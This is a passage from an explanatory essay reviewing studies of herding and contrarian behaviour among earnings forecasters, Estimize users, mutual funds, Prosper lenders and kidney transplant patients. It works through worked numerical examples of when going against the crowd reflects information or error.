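The regression described earlier tests whether forecasters move the right distance from the consensus. In *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, Zitzewitz (2001) applied a method of this kind to I/B/E/S data and found that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. An analyst whose evidence justified a forecast 5 cents above the consensus would typically have forecast 12 cents above it.

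In the simple model, forecasters would do better to copy the consensus once the factor exceeds two, and 2.4 is above that limit. Chen and Jiang's estimate for all forecasts together implies a much lower factor, about 1.2 by their formula. At that level, a forecaster still achieves more than nine-tenths of the reduction in squared error that her private information makes possible.

But that average combines the opposite errors mentioned earlier, since analysts went too far above the consensus and not far enough below it. Even when forecasts matched the consensus, they were about 13 cents too high on average. Each extra cent above the consensus added 0.75 cents to the overestimate, and each extra cent below it added 0.14 cents. For forecasts 10 cents away from the consensus, these estimates imply the following averages:

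| Forecast | Forecast is too high by | Consensus is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents above the consensus | 20.3 cents | 10.3 cents |
| 10 cents below the consensus | 14.2 cents | 24.2 cents |

Analysts who went above the consensus generally moved away from the actual result, while those who went below it moved closer. The optimists did have some information, since the consensus was less inflated when they went above it than when they matched it, but they raised their forecasts far more than that information justified.

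Chen and Jiang's count of overshoots shows the same difference. Analysts overshot 67.4 percent of the time when they forecast above the consensus and 41.2 percent of the time when they forecast below it. The rate for all forecasts, 50.6 percent, was close to the ideal 50 percent only because more forecasts were below the consensus than above it. If both directions count equally, the average is 54.3 percent.

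General optimism could produce the same difference between the two rates. If an analyst adds a few cents to every forecast, she will overshoot more often when she is above the consensus and less often when she is below it, even if she weights her information perfectly. Averaging the two rates largely removes this effect. The regression also helps rule out optimism as the full explanation, because adding the same amount to every forecast would raise the average error without changing how the error grows with distance from the consensus.

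Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that allows for general optimism or pessimism, for information that analysts share, for industry-wide surprises and for news that arrives between forecasts. They also concluded that analysts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

### Holding back and exaggerating at once

The same forecast can hold back what an analyst knows, as Clement and Tse's herders do, and also exaggerate her difference from the consensus, even though these seem like opposites. Suppose an analyst's last forecast was $1.00, the consensus is $1.20, and her best estimate is now $1.18. If she publishes $1.10, Clement and Tse's rule classifies the forecast as herding, and she has moved too little, because her best estimate is 8 cents higher. But she is also exaggerating her difference from the consensus, because her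 forecast is 10 cents below it and her evidence justifies only 2.

Zitzewitz found that analysts gave too much weight to their private information from the previous period and didn't learn enough from their last error. This anchoring to their own earlier views can keep their forecasts away from the consensus even if they have no wish to stand out.

Studies define "herding" differently. According to *Examining Financial Analyst Herding Behavior in Collectivistic versus Individualistic Countries*, Bernhardt and colleagues use the word only for analysts who bias their forecasts away from their own best estimate and towards the consensus. An analyst who revises her best estimate after seeing the consensus, and reports it, isn't herding in this sense, although Clement and Tse's rule may classify her forecast as herding. Analysts do respond to one another. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other’s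 Forecasts?* estimates that when one analyst issues a forecast a cent above another's, the other raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. She could still be overshooting if correct reasoning would have moved her further.

### How a forecast can overshoot and still win

Suppose the consensus is typically off by 10 cents. Ruth, like the exaggerating forecaster in the earlier example, gives her private estimate three-quarters of the weight when it deserves half. Paul's private estimate is typically off by 30 cents, and he correctly gives it only a tenth of the weight. (The typical errors here are square roots of average squared errors.)

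| | Typical distance from the consensus | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who exaggerates | 10.6 cents | 7.9 cents |
| Ruth, if she weighted correctly | 7.1 cents | 7.1 cents |
| Paul, who weights correctly | 3.2 cents | 9.5 cents |

Ruth's forecasts are too bold, but they are still more accurate than Paul's because she knows more. If Paul copied her boldness because she is more accurate, his forecasts would get worse, since he doesn't have the knowledge to justify it.

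Ruth would lose her advantage if she exaggerated by Zitzewitz's factor of 2.4. Her typical error would then be 12.2 cents, larger than both Paul's and the consensus's. So it is hard to see how bold forecasts could be more accurate if the best-informed analysts all exaggerated that much, though they could be if weaker analysts did most of the exaggerating.

### Who exaggerates?

Chen and Jiang's results suggest that weaker analysts exaggerate more. Their measure of ability depends only on whether a forecast is on the right side of the consensus, so exaggeration doesn't affect it. They also applied this measure to the results known at the time of each forecast, which gave them the analyst's track record up to that point. They then compared analysts who had similar track records but different ability as measured over the whole period.

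Each extra cent above the consensus added 0.79 cents more to the forecast error of an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability than to that of one at the 75th. For forecasts below the consensus, the difference was 0.64 cents. Analysts named to *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual list of stars also exaggerated less.

Chen and Jiang found that analysts with better track records exaggerated more than equally able colleagues, perhaps because a run of good forecasts had made them overconfident. But an analyst who judges her ability only by her past results cannot know that she is worse than her record suggests. Chen and Jiang therefore think that weaker analysts know they are weak and exaggerate deliberately, hoping to pass for strong ones. This would work to some extent, because strong analysts do stand further from the consensus.

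Business interests may also matter. Analysts overweighted good news about a company more if their employer would underwrite its securities within the next two years, but not if their employer had already done so. This difference is hard to explain by sincere enthusiasm. Chen and Jiang acknowledge that causation could run the other way, since an optimistic analyst may help her bank win the business.

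Yin and Zhang studied how competition for rank affects analysts' forecasts. At one leading investment bank, stars on *Institutional Investor*'s list earned 61 percent more than other analysts after allowing for differences such as experience. An analyst who is behind partway through the year gains little by repeating the consensus, because she can't overtake rivals by making the same forecast they do. Yin and Zhang found that the odds of becoming bolder were 15 to 25 percent lower for the highest-ranked analyst than for the lowest-ranked. The difference was larger late in the year, when those behind had less time to catch up.

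An increase in boldness was also less informative when it came from analysts who were behind than when it came from the leaders. So if investors treat every bold forecast as a sign of private information, they will sometimes be relying on desperate gambles by analysts who were behind.

Confidence may still influence whether analysts make bold forecasts. Durand, Limkriangkrai and Fung (2014), in *The behavioral basis of sell-side analysts' herding*, found that analysts moved away from the consensus as their confidence rose and towards it as their confidence fell. But their confidence may not have reflected how much they knew, since both it and their tendency to leave the herd increased as companies became harder to analyse.

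Researchers disagree about whether analysts want to stand out. *Do Financial Analysts Herd* uses a different test, which measures how the spread of forecasts changes with the number of forecasters. In theory, a larger group should agree more closely if its members want to be near one another (herding), and less closely if they want to be different (anti-herding). The results for I/B/E/S analysts strongly supported herding. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* finds no support for herding or anti-herding motivated by career concerns.

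Part of the disagreement is about what each test can detect. An analyst who wants to be near her colleagues can still overshoot if she thinks too highly of her own estimate. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2017) shows that the results of herding tests depend on whether forecasters disagree because of private information or noise in their forecasts. Like the recording errors discussed earlier, such noise can look like exaggeration even when forecasters have no strategy.

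### Different markets and different kinds of advice

Choi, Mira and Taylor (2021), in *Local versus foreign analysts' forecast accuracy*, list two American studies, including Clement and Tse's, in which bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, and two British studies in which they were less accurate. (Mira and Taylor wrote one of the British studies.) Correct reasoning can produce either result, as the two-quality example showed, so this difference doesn't mean that analysts in one country reason better than those in the other.

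Choi and colleagues compared three groups of analysts who covered companies in seven emerging Asian markets. Local analysts worked at brokerages in the company's own country, expatriates worked at foreign brokerages there, and the third group worked abroad. Local analysts were the most accurate overall. They made the most accurate bold forecasts but some of the least accurate herding forecasts.

One explanation is that some local analysts have good sources and use them, while others lack the skill or resources of the large international firms, have little to add, and copy other forecasts. Choi and colleagues regard bold forecasts as the better test of what analysts know, because anyone can mimic a consensus. On this explanation, choosing analysts who are both local and bold selects those with good information. An investor could use this to decide whose forecasts to read, but a poorly informed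 local analyst wouldn't become more accurate by making bold forecasts.

Analysts seem to follow the crowd more when they advise investors to buy, hold or sell shares. Chen and Jiang cite a 2000 study by Ivo Welch, which found that analysts herd in their recommendations, especially when the consensus is too optimistic. If analysts followed the consensus because it was well informed, they should have followed it most when it was right.

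Recommendations are harder to judge than earnings forecasts, because a recommendation can itself move the share price, while a forecast can be publicly checked against the earnings a company announces. This may be why analysts feel freer to follow the crowd or please a client when they make recommendations. But investors seem to make some allowance for herding. *Analysts Might Herd but Don't Trample Investors* (Emory Business, 2011) reports that Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim looked at recommendations for 5,714 companies between 1993 and 2005 and found that share prices reacted more when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when she moved towards it.

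### People who call the crash

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a model of forecasting and find consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts collected by the *Wall Street Journal*.

Suppose a crash happens one year in 50, and 80 out of 100 forecasters are careful. Each careful forecaster predicts 10 percent of crashes and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of normal years. The other 20 overreact to whatever they hear. Each of them predicts 60 percent of crashes but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of normal years.

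When the crash comes, 8 careful forecasters and 12 overreactors will have predicted it. Overreactors make up three-fifths of this group, though they are only a fifth of all the forecasters. Over 50 years, a careful forecaster is right in about 49 and an overreactor in about 45. An employer who hired someone because she had predicted the crash would therefore probably get one of the worse forecasters. According to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who get one big prediction right may be "one-hit wonders".

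Denrell and Fang's warning doesn't conflict with Clement and Tse's result, because Clement and Tse compared average accuracy and included the bold forecasts that went wrong. The warning applies when people choose whom to admire after they know what happened. It is also about extreme forecasts, and most bold earnings forecasts are only a few cents from the consensus.

### Hiding the crowd

In the studies so far, analysts chose how bold to be, which makes it hard to separate the effect of boldness from the reasons for it. The Estimize experiment came closer because it randomized who could see the other forecasts.

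Estimize opened in 2011. About a third of the 2,516 users in Da and Huang's main sample were financial professionals, and the rest included students and technology workers. Users earn points for beating the Wall Street consensus and lose points for doing worse. The number of points at stake rises steeply as forecasts get bolder, so a user with no private information has little to gain from being different.

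Before making a forecast, users could normally open a page showing the Estimize consensus and everyone's individual forecasts. Those who opened it overshot by an average of 15 percent of their distance from the consensus, compared with 42 percent for those who didn't. But users may have skipped the page because they already knew a lot, which would make this comparison misleading.

In the second and third quarters of 2015, Da and Huang had Estimize hide its users' forecasts of randomly chosen companies from randomly chosen visitors, who could still see the Wall Street consensus. They matched each forecast these visitors made with one that another user had made within 24 hours while able to see the full page, so timing can't explain much of the difference between the two.

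The blind forecasts were less accurate by a little over 0.2 cents. This is only about 2 percent of these users' average past error, but it means seeing the crowd helped the individual forecaster. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings than the average of the matched forecasts in 62 of 103 cases.

How can worse forecasts have a better average? Da and Huang use the fact that

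squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share and three people privately estimate 110, 104 and 92. Their average is 102. Now suppose they publish in that order, and each moves halfway from her own estimate to the average of the forecasts already there. They publish 110, 107 and 100.25.

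| | Private estimates | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 60 | 49.7 |
| Diversity | 56 | 16.6 |
| Squared error of the average | 4 | 33.1 |

As a group, the later forecasters are more accurate than their own estimates were. But they repeat part of the first forecaster's mistake, and the low estimate that would have offset it largely disappears, so the average is off by almost 6 cents instead of 2.

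The evidence that this happened on Estimize is good but not overwhelming. If the two kinds of average were equally accurate, a given one would be closer in at least 62 of 103 independent comparisons about one time in 40 (Da and Huang report a much smaller probability). In a pilot with 13 companies, users could revise their blind forecasts after seeing the others. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 companies, less accurate for 2 and tied for 1. But most of the differences were well under a cent, and the largest was for the drugmaker Gilead, where the revisions brought the average almost 3 cents closer to the truth. The total error for all 13 companies was practically the same before and after revision.

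Because of these results, in November 2015 Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57 percent of the time before the experiment and 64 percent of the time after the change, for the same companies. Other things may also have changed. But the comparison with Wall Street allows for quarters in which earnings were unusually easy or hard to predict, and an increase in the number of users taking part doesn't explain the improvement.

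Users gave less weight to their private information when the page showed forecasts by influential users, whom Da and Huang identified partly by tracking whose forecasts other users viewed. These influential users were no more accurate than the others, and their early errors tended to remain in the final consensus.

The experiment answers a different question from Clement and Tse's. Clement and Tse compare analysts who chose to move away from the consensus with those who chose to move toward it, and the bold analysts may well have moved away because they had learned something. The blind users on Estimize had learned nothing extra and couldn't see the consensus, so they had less information and did a little worse. An analyst who stopped looking at the consensus because bold forecasts have succeeded would be in the same position.

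### Bold forecasts and bold people

Drake and colleagues' results suggest that it is difficult for an investor to find and follow the better type of analyst, whether habitually bold or habitually cautious. They used a machine-learning method to sort forecast revisions into five groups by the public information the revisions seemed to reflect. Herder revisions followed other analysts, contrarian revisions moved against them, and independent revisions gave little weight to any public information. Of the other two groups, one relied on company fundamentals and one had no clear pattern.

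Analysts rarely kept to one type. Among those who covered three companies in a quarter, only 6.7 percent made all three forecasts of the same type. If analysts had picked at random among five equally common types, the figure would have been 4 percent. Analysts also changed type from quarter to quarter when forecasting the same company.

Accuracy was not very persistent either. The pairing of analyst and company explained only 5.6 percent of the variation in analysts' accuracy rankings. Zitzewitz, by contrast, found that the future forecasts of the top 10 percent of analysts contained about six times as much information as those of the bottom 40 percent. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zitzewitz measured how much new information a forecast adds, while accuracy rankings also depend on luck and on how much the analyst exaggerates. A well-informed analyst who exaggerates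 can rank poorly for accuracy but still be useful if readers move the forecasts back towards the consensus.

How much a forecast improves the consensus also depends on the types of forecast already included. For a typical company, Drake and colleagues estimate that adding a forecast of a new type improved the accuracy of the consensus 44 percent more than adding another of a type already there. Adding an independent forecast helped four times as much as adding one based on company fundamentals.

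## How do investors, lenders and doctors who go against the crowd fare?

Mutual funds that trade against other institutions earn about 2 percentage points a year more than funds that follow them, mainly because their managers seem to know more. On the lending website Prosper, loans that attracted more money than they needed were less likely to default, so lenders had some reason to follow one another. Patients waiting for a kidney become less willing to accept one that others have refused, but it is hard to tell whether they are right, because no one can see how a kidney would have worked if it is never transplanted.

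### Funds that follow other funds

Large American investors have to disclose their shareholdings every quarter, so researchers can work out what each one bought and sold. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, used these disclosures to study 2,255 actively managed US share funds between 1990 and 2009. For each fund and quarter, they measured how closely its trades tracked what institutions as a group had bought in the previous quarter. Two funds that both invest in small, cheap companies will often buy the same shares without copying each other, so the researchers controlled for each company's size, recent return and ratio of accounting value to market value. They averaged each fund's results over its history, giving more weight to recent quarters.

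The crowd traded first, so this measure comes closer to capturing imitation than a count of funds that trade alike at the same time. But managers couldn't have seen everything the crowd had done, because institutions have up to 45 days after a quarter ends to report their holdings. Funds' tendency to follow or oppose the crowd was also weak. On a scale that works much like a correlation, the 10% of funds that followed the crowd most averaged 0.15, and the 10% that went against it most averaged −0.10. Even among the strongest herders, most of the variation in trades was unrelated to the crowd's earlier trades.

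The table shows these two groups' returns in the following quarter, in percent per month. The risk-adjusted figures subtract what a fund would have earned from its exposure to the whole market, small companies, cheap companies and recent winners.

| | Most against the crowd | Most with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Return after fees | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Risk-adjusted return after fees | 0.01 | −0.14 |
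| Risk-adjusted return before fees | 0.12 | −0.03 |

The gap in the first row is 2.28 percent a year, and it ranges from 1.68 to 2.52 percent depending on the method of adjusting for risk. The gap also persisted, at 0.15 percentage points a month when Jiang and Verardo followed the funds for one year and 0.10 when they followed them for two.

An investor who picked the funds that opposed the crowd would have done little better than the benchmark, since fees took nearly all of the advantage. Before fees, the herding funds' risk-adjusted return was indistinguishable from zero. If imitating others had been losing them money, they should have fallen clearly behind the benchmark. Their choices look ordinary, so a manager who did the opposite would have gained almost nothing.

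### When a popular share is already expensive

Buyers push up the price of a popular share, so it can be a bad purchase even when the company is good. This differs from a guessing game, where the reward for a correct guess doesn't depend on how many people have already made it.

Suppose a share will be worth $150 if a company does well and $50 if it does badly, and that, judging by other investors' purchases, the odds are 4:1 that it will do well. The share is then worth $130 on average. If the price has already risen to $130, people who follow the crowd and buy are right about the company four times in five but make no profit on average. If investors have counted the same evidence several times and pushed the price to $140, followers are right just as often but lose an average of $10 a share. If the price has only reached $110, they gain an average of $20.

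Investment returns therefore show whether the price has moved too far or not far enough, rather than how good the crowd is at recognising good companies.

Prices also change how a sensible person should use her own evidence, which is why Bikhchandani and colleagues treat markets separately from settings where the cost of a choice is fixed. Suppose a share's price is $130 and an investor has a private signal that is right two times in three. If the signal is bad, the odds that the share is worth the higher amount fall to 2:1 and she values it at about $117, so she should sell. If the signal is good, the odds rise to 8:1 and she values it at about $139, so she should buy. In the simple guessing game she would have followed the crowd in both cases, but here the price already reflects the crowd's information, which gives her a reason to act on her own signal.

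If prices are roughly right, a fund that copies last quarter's purchases should earn an ordinary return and earn less than funds whose managers know something the price doesn't reflect. This is close to what the table shows.

### Skill or a reward for taking the other side

A fund can also profit from opposing the crowd without knowing anything about the companies. When many institutions sell a share at once, they may push its price below its value, and whoever buys from them gains when the price recovers.

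To check whether this explained the gap, Jiang and Verardo looked at the third of shares in which institutions' total holdings had changed least, where there was little buying or selling pressure to profit from. They ranked these shares by whether they were held mostly by funds that opposed the crowd or by funds that followed it. The fifth most associated with opponents outperformed the fifth most associated with followers by 0.38 percent a month after risk adjustment. This suggests that funds that oppose the crowd are better at choosing shares even when there is no crowd to oppose.

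Those funds also tended to trade before everyone else. Their purchases predicted what institutions as a group would buy in the next quarter, whereas the herding funds' purchases didn't. Some of the early traders may buy on good information and sell after others have bought. Such a fund looks like a deviant when it sells, but it may have reached the crowd's conclusion first.

Wei, Wermers and Yao reached a similar result with a different measure in *Uncommon Value* (2012). They scored each US share fund from −5 to 5 by how often, and how heavily, it traded against the majority of funds in the same quarter. Some of that majority may have traded after the fund did, so a high score doesn't show that the manager knowingly deviated. Between 1995 and 2008, the shares held by the most contrarian fifth of funds beat those held by the least contrarian fifth by 1.47 percent over the next four quarters,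 after adjusting for company size, valuation and recent share performance.

Even the most contrarian fifth of traders went against the majority only 53 percent of the time, and their trades had little in common with one another's. They do not seem to have simply followed a rule of doing the opposite of the majority.

The timing of contrarian funds' gains suggests that both skill and selling pressure mattered. When these funds bought shares that others were selling heavily, they gained mostly in the third and fourth quarters afterwards, as they would if prices took time to recover from the selling. When they bought shares that others were selling only lightly, they did well in the next quarter, which is more likely to reflect good information. The published version of *Uncommon Value* also reports that contrarian funds did better than others when they traded with the majority, which can't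 be explained by going against the crowd.

Hedge fund researchers sometimes call a fund "contrarian" if it tends to buy shares with low past returns. Chief Investment Officer's *Majority of Hedge Funds Are Contrarian, Study Finds* describes research by Mark Grinblatt and colleagues in which such funds beat their benchmarks by 2.4 percent a year. Two-thirds of hedge funds were contrarian in this sense, so these funds were acting like most of their competitors.

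The mutual fund evidence is mostly about who is better informed. If people reason correctly, the well-informed will deviate more and do better, and the herding funds' ordinary returns before fees don't suggest that they imitated too much. Concern for reputation probably plays a part too. Jiang and Verardo found that inexperienced managers were more likely to lose their jobs, that following the crowd reduced this risk, and that the performance gap between managers who herded and those who went against the crowd was wider among the inexperienced. A manager with little skill may therefore help his own career by following the crowd.

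### Lending alongside strangers

Prosper lets people borrow from many small lenders at once. In its early years, a borrower posted a listing with the amount she wanted, between $1,000 and $25,000, and the highest interest rate she would pay. Lenders could see her credit grade, her debts relative to her income, any endorsements from friends and how much other lenders had already offered. If the listing didn't reach the full amount, usually within seven days, there was no loan and the lenders got their money back.

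This gives lenders a reason to prefer popular listings even if they learn nothing from one another, since money offered to an unpopular listing will probably sit idle. Listings can also attract money day after day because of something lenders see and researchers don't, such as a good photograph. Zhang and Liu (2012), in *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets*, therefore compared each listing with itself on different days and adjusted for how much money it still needed. In a sample of 49,693 listings from 2006 to 2008, an additional $1,000 brought in another $256 the next day.

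Zhang and Liu tested whether lenders were just copying one another by comparing how they responded to the same amount of earlier lending to different borrowers. For example, two borrowers might each have raised $1,000, one with the best credit grade and the other with the worst. The first borrower's grade is enough to explain why people lent to her. The second borrower's backers must have seen something good that outweighed her grade, so their money is stronger evidence in her favor. A lender who simply copies will respond equally to both, but one who considers why others lent should respond more to the second.

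An additional $1,000 in funding brought in $214 more the next day for borrowers with a poor or missing credit grade than for other borrowers. It brought in slightly less for borrowers who had endorsements or belonged to one of Prosper's member groups, since these advantages could explain some of their popularity.

Lenders can reason this way and still start from wrong beliefs. When they saw money going to a group member, they were right to look for an explanation other than her creditworthiness. But they also thought her membership made her a safer borrower, and in fact group members defaulted at about twice the rate of otherwise similar borrowers.

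### Did the popular loans get repaid?

Zhang and Liu had repayment records for 5,940 of the loans, of which 359 had defaulted by August 2008. Lenders could keep bidding on a fully funded listing by accepting a lower interest rate, so offers often totaled well above the amount requested. The average successful listing was for about $6,100 and attracted about $11,500 in offers. Each additional 1 percent of funding was associated with a 0.2 percent lower risk of default, so a borrower offered twice what she asked for was almost a fifth less likely to default than a similar borrower offered just enough.

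The crowd may have helped cause this. Successful borrowers offered to pay an average of 20.7 percent interest, but by the last day the bidding had lowered the rate to 15.1 percent. On a three-year loan of $6,000, that reduces the monthly payment from about $225 to $208, which makes the loan easier to repay. Zhang and Liu allowed for the rate each borrower first offered, but not for how far the bidding lowered it.

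The lower rate also creates the same problem as a high share price, because a popular loan is safer but pays less. Comparing default rates doesn't show whether the safety was worth the lost interest, since a lender who avoided popular loans could have had more defaults and still earned more.

Zhang and Liu also estimated how much money each listing would have attracted if lenders had ignored its credit grade and other features when interpreting the crowd. Actual funding predicted defaults better than this estimate did, which they take as further evidence that the herding was rational. But they based the estimate on the first day's funding, while the actual total also reflects anything later lenders knew. The actual total would probably have predicted defaults better even if many of those lenders had followed the crowd too readily.

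Overall, the Prosper evidence favours rational herding over blind copying, because lenders considered why a listing was popular. It doesn't show that they gave popularity the right weight.

### What a large bid reveals

A lender could learn from the crowd by counting the other lenders or by looking at how much each has lent. Yao, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Revealed Wisdom of the Crowd*, compared the two using 29,900 loans that Prosper's lenders funded in 2011 and 2012. By then, Prosper set the interest rates itself, and lenders could no longer offer more than the borrower had requested. This removes the problem of popular loans getting lower interest rates.

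The number of bids did not help predict how much of a loan the borrower would fail to repay, once Yao and colleagues accounted for her credit record and the terms of the loan. The size of the bids was more useful. They counted a bid as large if it was more than three standard deviations above that week's average. With everything else held at typical values, each additional large bid was associated with about $33 less in unpaid debt. If the bid was also larger than that lender's usual bid, the figure was $45, and if the lender made that bid in the first half of the funding period, it was $68.

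A $5,000 loan could come from 200 people who each lend Prosper's minimum of $25 or from five who each lend $1,000. The 200 may have hardly looked at the borrower, since people often bid the minimum just to spread their money over many loans. The five each have more to lose if they are wrong. Large early bids are especially informative because those lenders have less of a crowd to copy. Zhang and Liu had likewise found that lenders on a listing's first day relied less on what others had done.

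Yao and colleagues tested how much the size and timing of bids improved predictions of default. They used a standard score, the chance that a model will rate a loan that defaults as riskier than one that is repaid. A model using borrower and loan information scored 72 percent, and adding the size and timing of bids raised this to 77 percent. With a more powerful model, the score rose from 76 to 78 percent. Most of the improvement came from the bids of ordinary lenders rather than experts.

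A lender who counts every bid as separate evidence in the borrower's favor will therefore overestimate how much a large number of bids shows. But the bids don't show how many lenders made this mistake. Someone who puts $25 into each of a hundred loans may realize that most other bidders know as little as she does.

None of these results show how the boldest deviants would have done. Researchers can check whether a popular loan defaulted after a lender declined it, but a loan that only one lender wanted to make was usually never issued. Of the listings Zhang and Liu studied, 88 percent failed to reach full funding, so nobody knows how many of those borrowers would have repaid.

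### A kidney that others have refused

When a kidney from a deceased donor becomes available in the United States, the transplant system offers it to compatible patients one at a time. *The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) describes the order as depending mostly on how long patients have waited, with some priority for a close tissue match. A patient who gets an offer can infer that everyone ahead of her refused the kidney, but she doesn't know why. She also has some evidence of her own, such as her doctor's opinion of the kidney.

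Deciding whether to accept a kidney offer is close to the guessing game, except that the earlier choices are always refusals. Zhang studied 9,384 offers of 275 kidneys to 338 patients in part of Texas. Patients accepted only 2.9 percent of the offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in the queue.

Some of the kidneys came in pairs from the same donor, so the two were medically almost identical. On average, one went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. This gap is weak evidence that early refusals influence later ones, though Zhang presents it as a first sign that they do. The second kidney has to go to a different patient from the first. Even if patients ignored earlier refusals and each had the same 2.9 percent chance of accepting, the second kidney would on average go to someone more than 30 places further down the list.

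The stronger evidence comes from a model of patients' decisions that accounts for tissue match, the kidney's time in cold storage and the chance of a better offer later. The model fitted the data best when it assumed that patients treated each refusal as a sign that the kidney was worse. Zhang also considered whether everyone knew of a problem with the kidney that was missing from the records, but this explained the choices less well.

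A patient offered a kidney that many others have refused will be far too pessimistic if she counts every refusal as a separate opinion when most patients were just following earlier ones. Suppose patients who judge for themselves refuse 95 percent of good kidneys, because most can wait for an even better one, and 99 percent of poor kidneys. If a kidney is equally likely to be good or poor at the start, a single refusal lowers the chance that it is good only to 49 percent. After thirty independent refusals, the chance is 22 percent. But if only the first five patients judged for themselves and the other twenty-five refused because of them, it is still 45 percent.

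People may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the kidney's quality. A fairly healthy patient might think a kidney is decent but prefer to wait, and those behind her will see only that she turned it down. In Zhang's simulations, patients made much better use of the available kidneys when they could learn why earlier patients had refused. This matters because patients refused more than 10 percent of donated kidneys until it was too late to use them, although the organisation that runs the waiting list considered most refused kidneys clinically acceptable.

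But sharing opinions doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Physicians' Responses to Other Physicians' Online Drug Reviews* (Ibuka and Nakajima, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which some doctors saw other doctors' ratings of a drug before rating it themselves. Their ratings moved strongly towards the ones they saw. This is good evidence that doctors influence one another, but greater agreement isn't evidence that they judged the drugs better.

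### Only an accepted kidney can succeed

The results of transplanting kidneys that somebody finally accepts can't by themselves show whether patients are right to follow earlier refusals. The people who accept are the deviants, and transplant results exist only for the kidneys they choose.

Suppose thirty patients have refused each of 100 kidneys, of which 40 are good. Patients further down the queue, with their doctors' help, accept 12 of the good ones and 6 of the poor ones. Two-thirds of these transplants succeed, although only 40 percent of the kidneys the earlier patients refused were good. The later patients did better because they had information that favoured the kidneys they accepted, so their success doesn't show that the earlier refusals were mistakes. Nobody finds out how the other 82 kidneys, 28 of them good, would have performed.

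Even a complete record of transplants would leave out what happens to patients who refuse a kidney. They go back to dialysis, which takes at least 9 to 12 hours a week, and may or may not get a better offer. A healthy patient near the top of the list may be right to refuse a kidney that an older patient with few other chances should accept. To judge these decisions, a researcher would have to compare similar patients who accepted and refused similar kidneys, and follow both groups for the same length of time.

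Zhang's data cover the patients, the kidneys and how well they matched, but not how long the transplants lasted. The model also assumes that patients interpret refusals correctly. It supports the view that patients learn from one another's refusals, but it can't show whether they give those refusals too much weight, so the evidence on kidneys doesn't favour either rational herding or excessive imitation.
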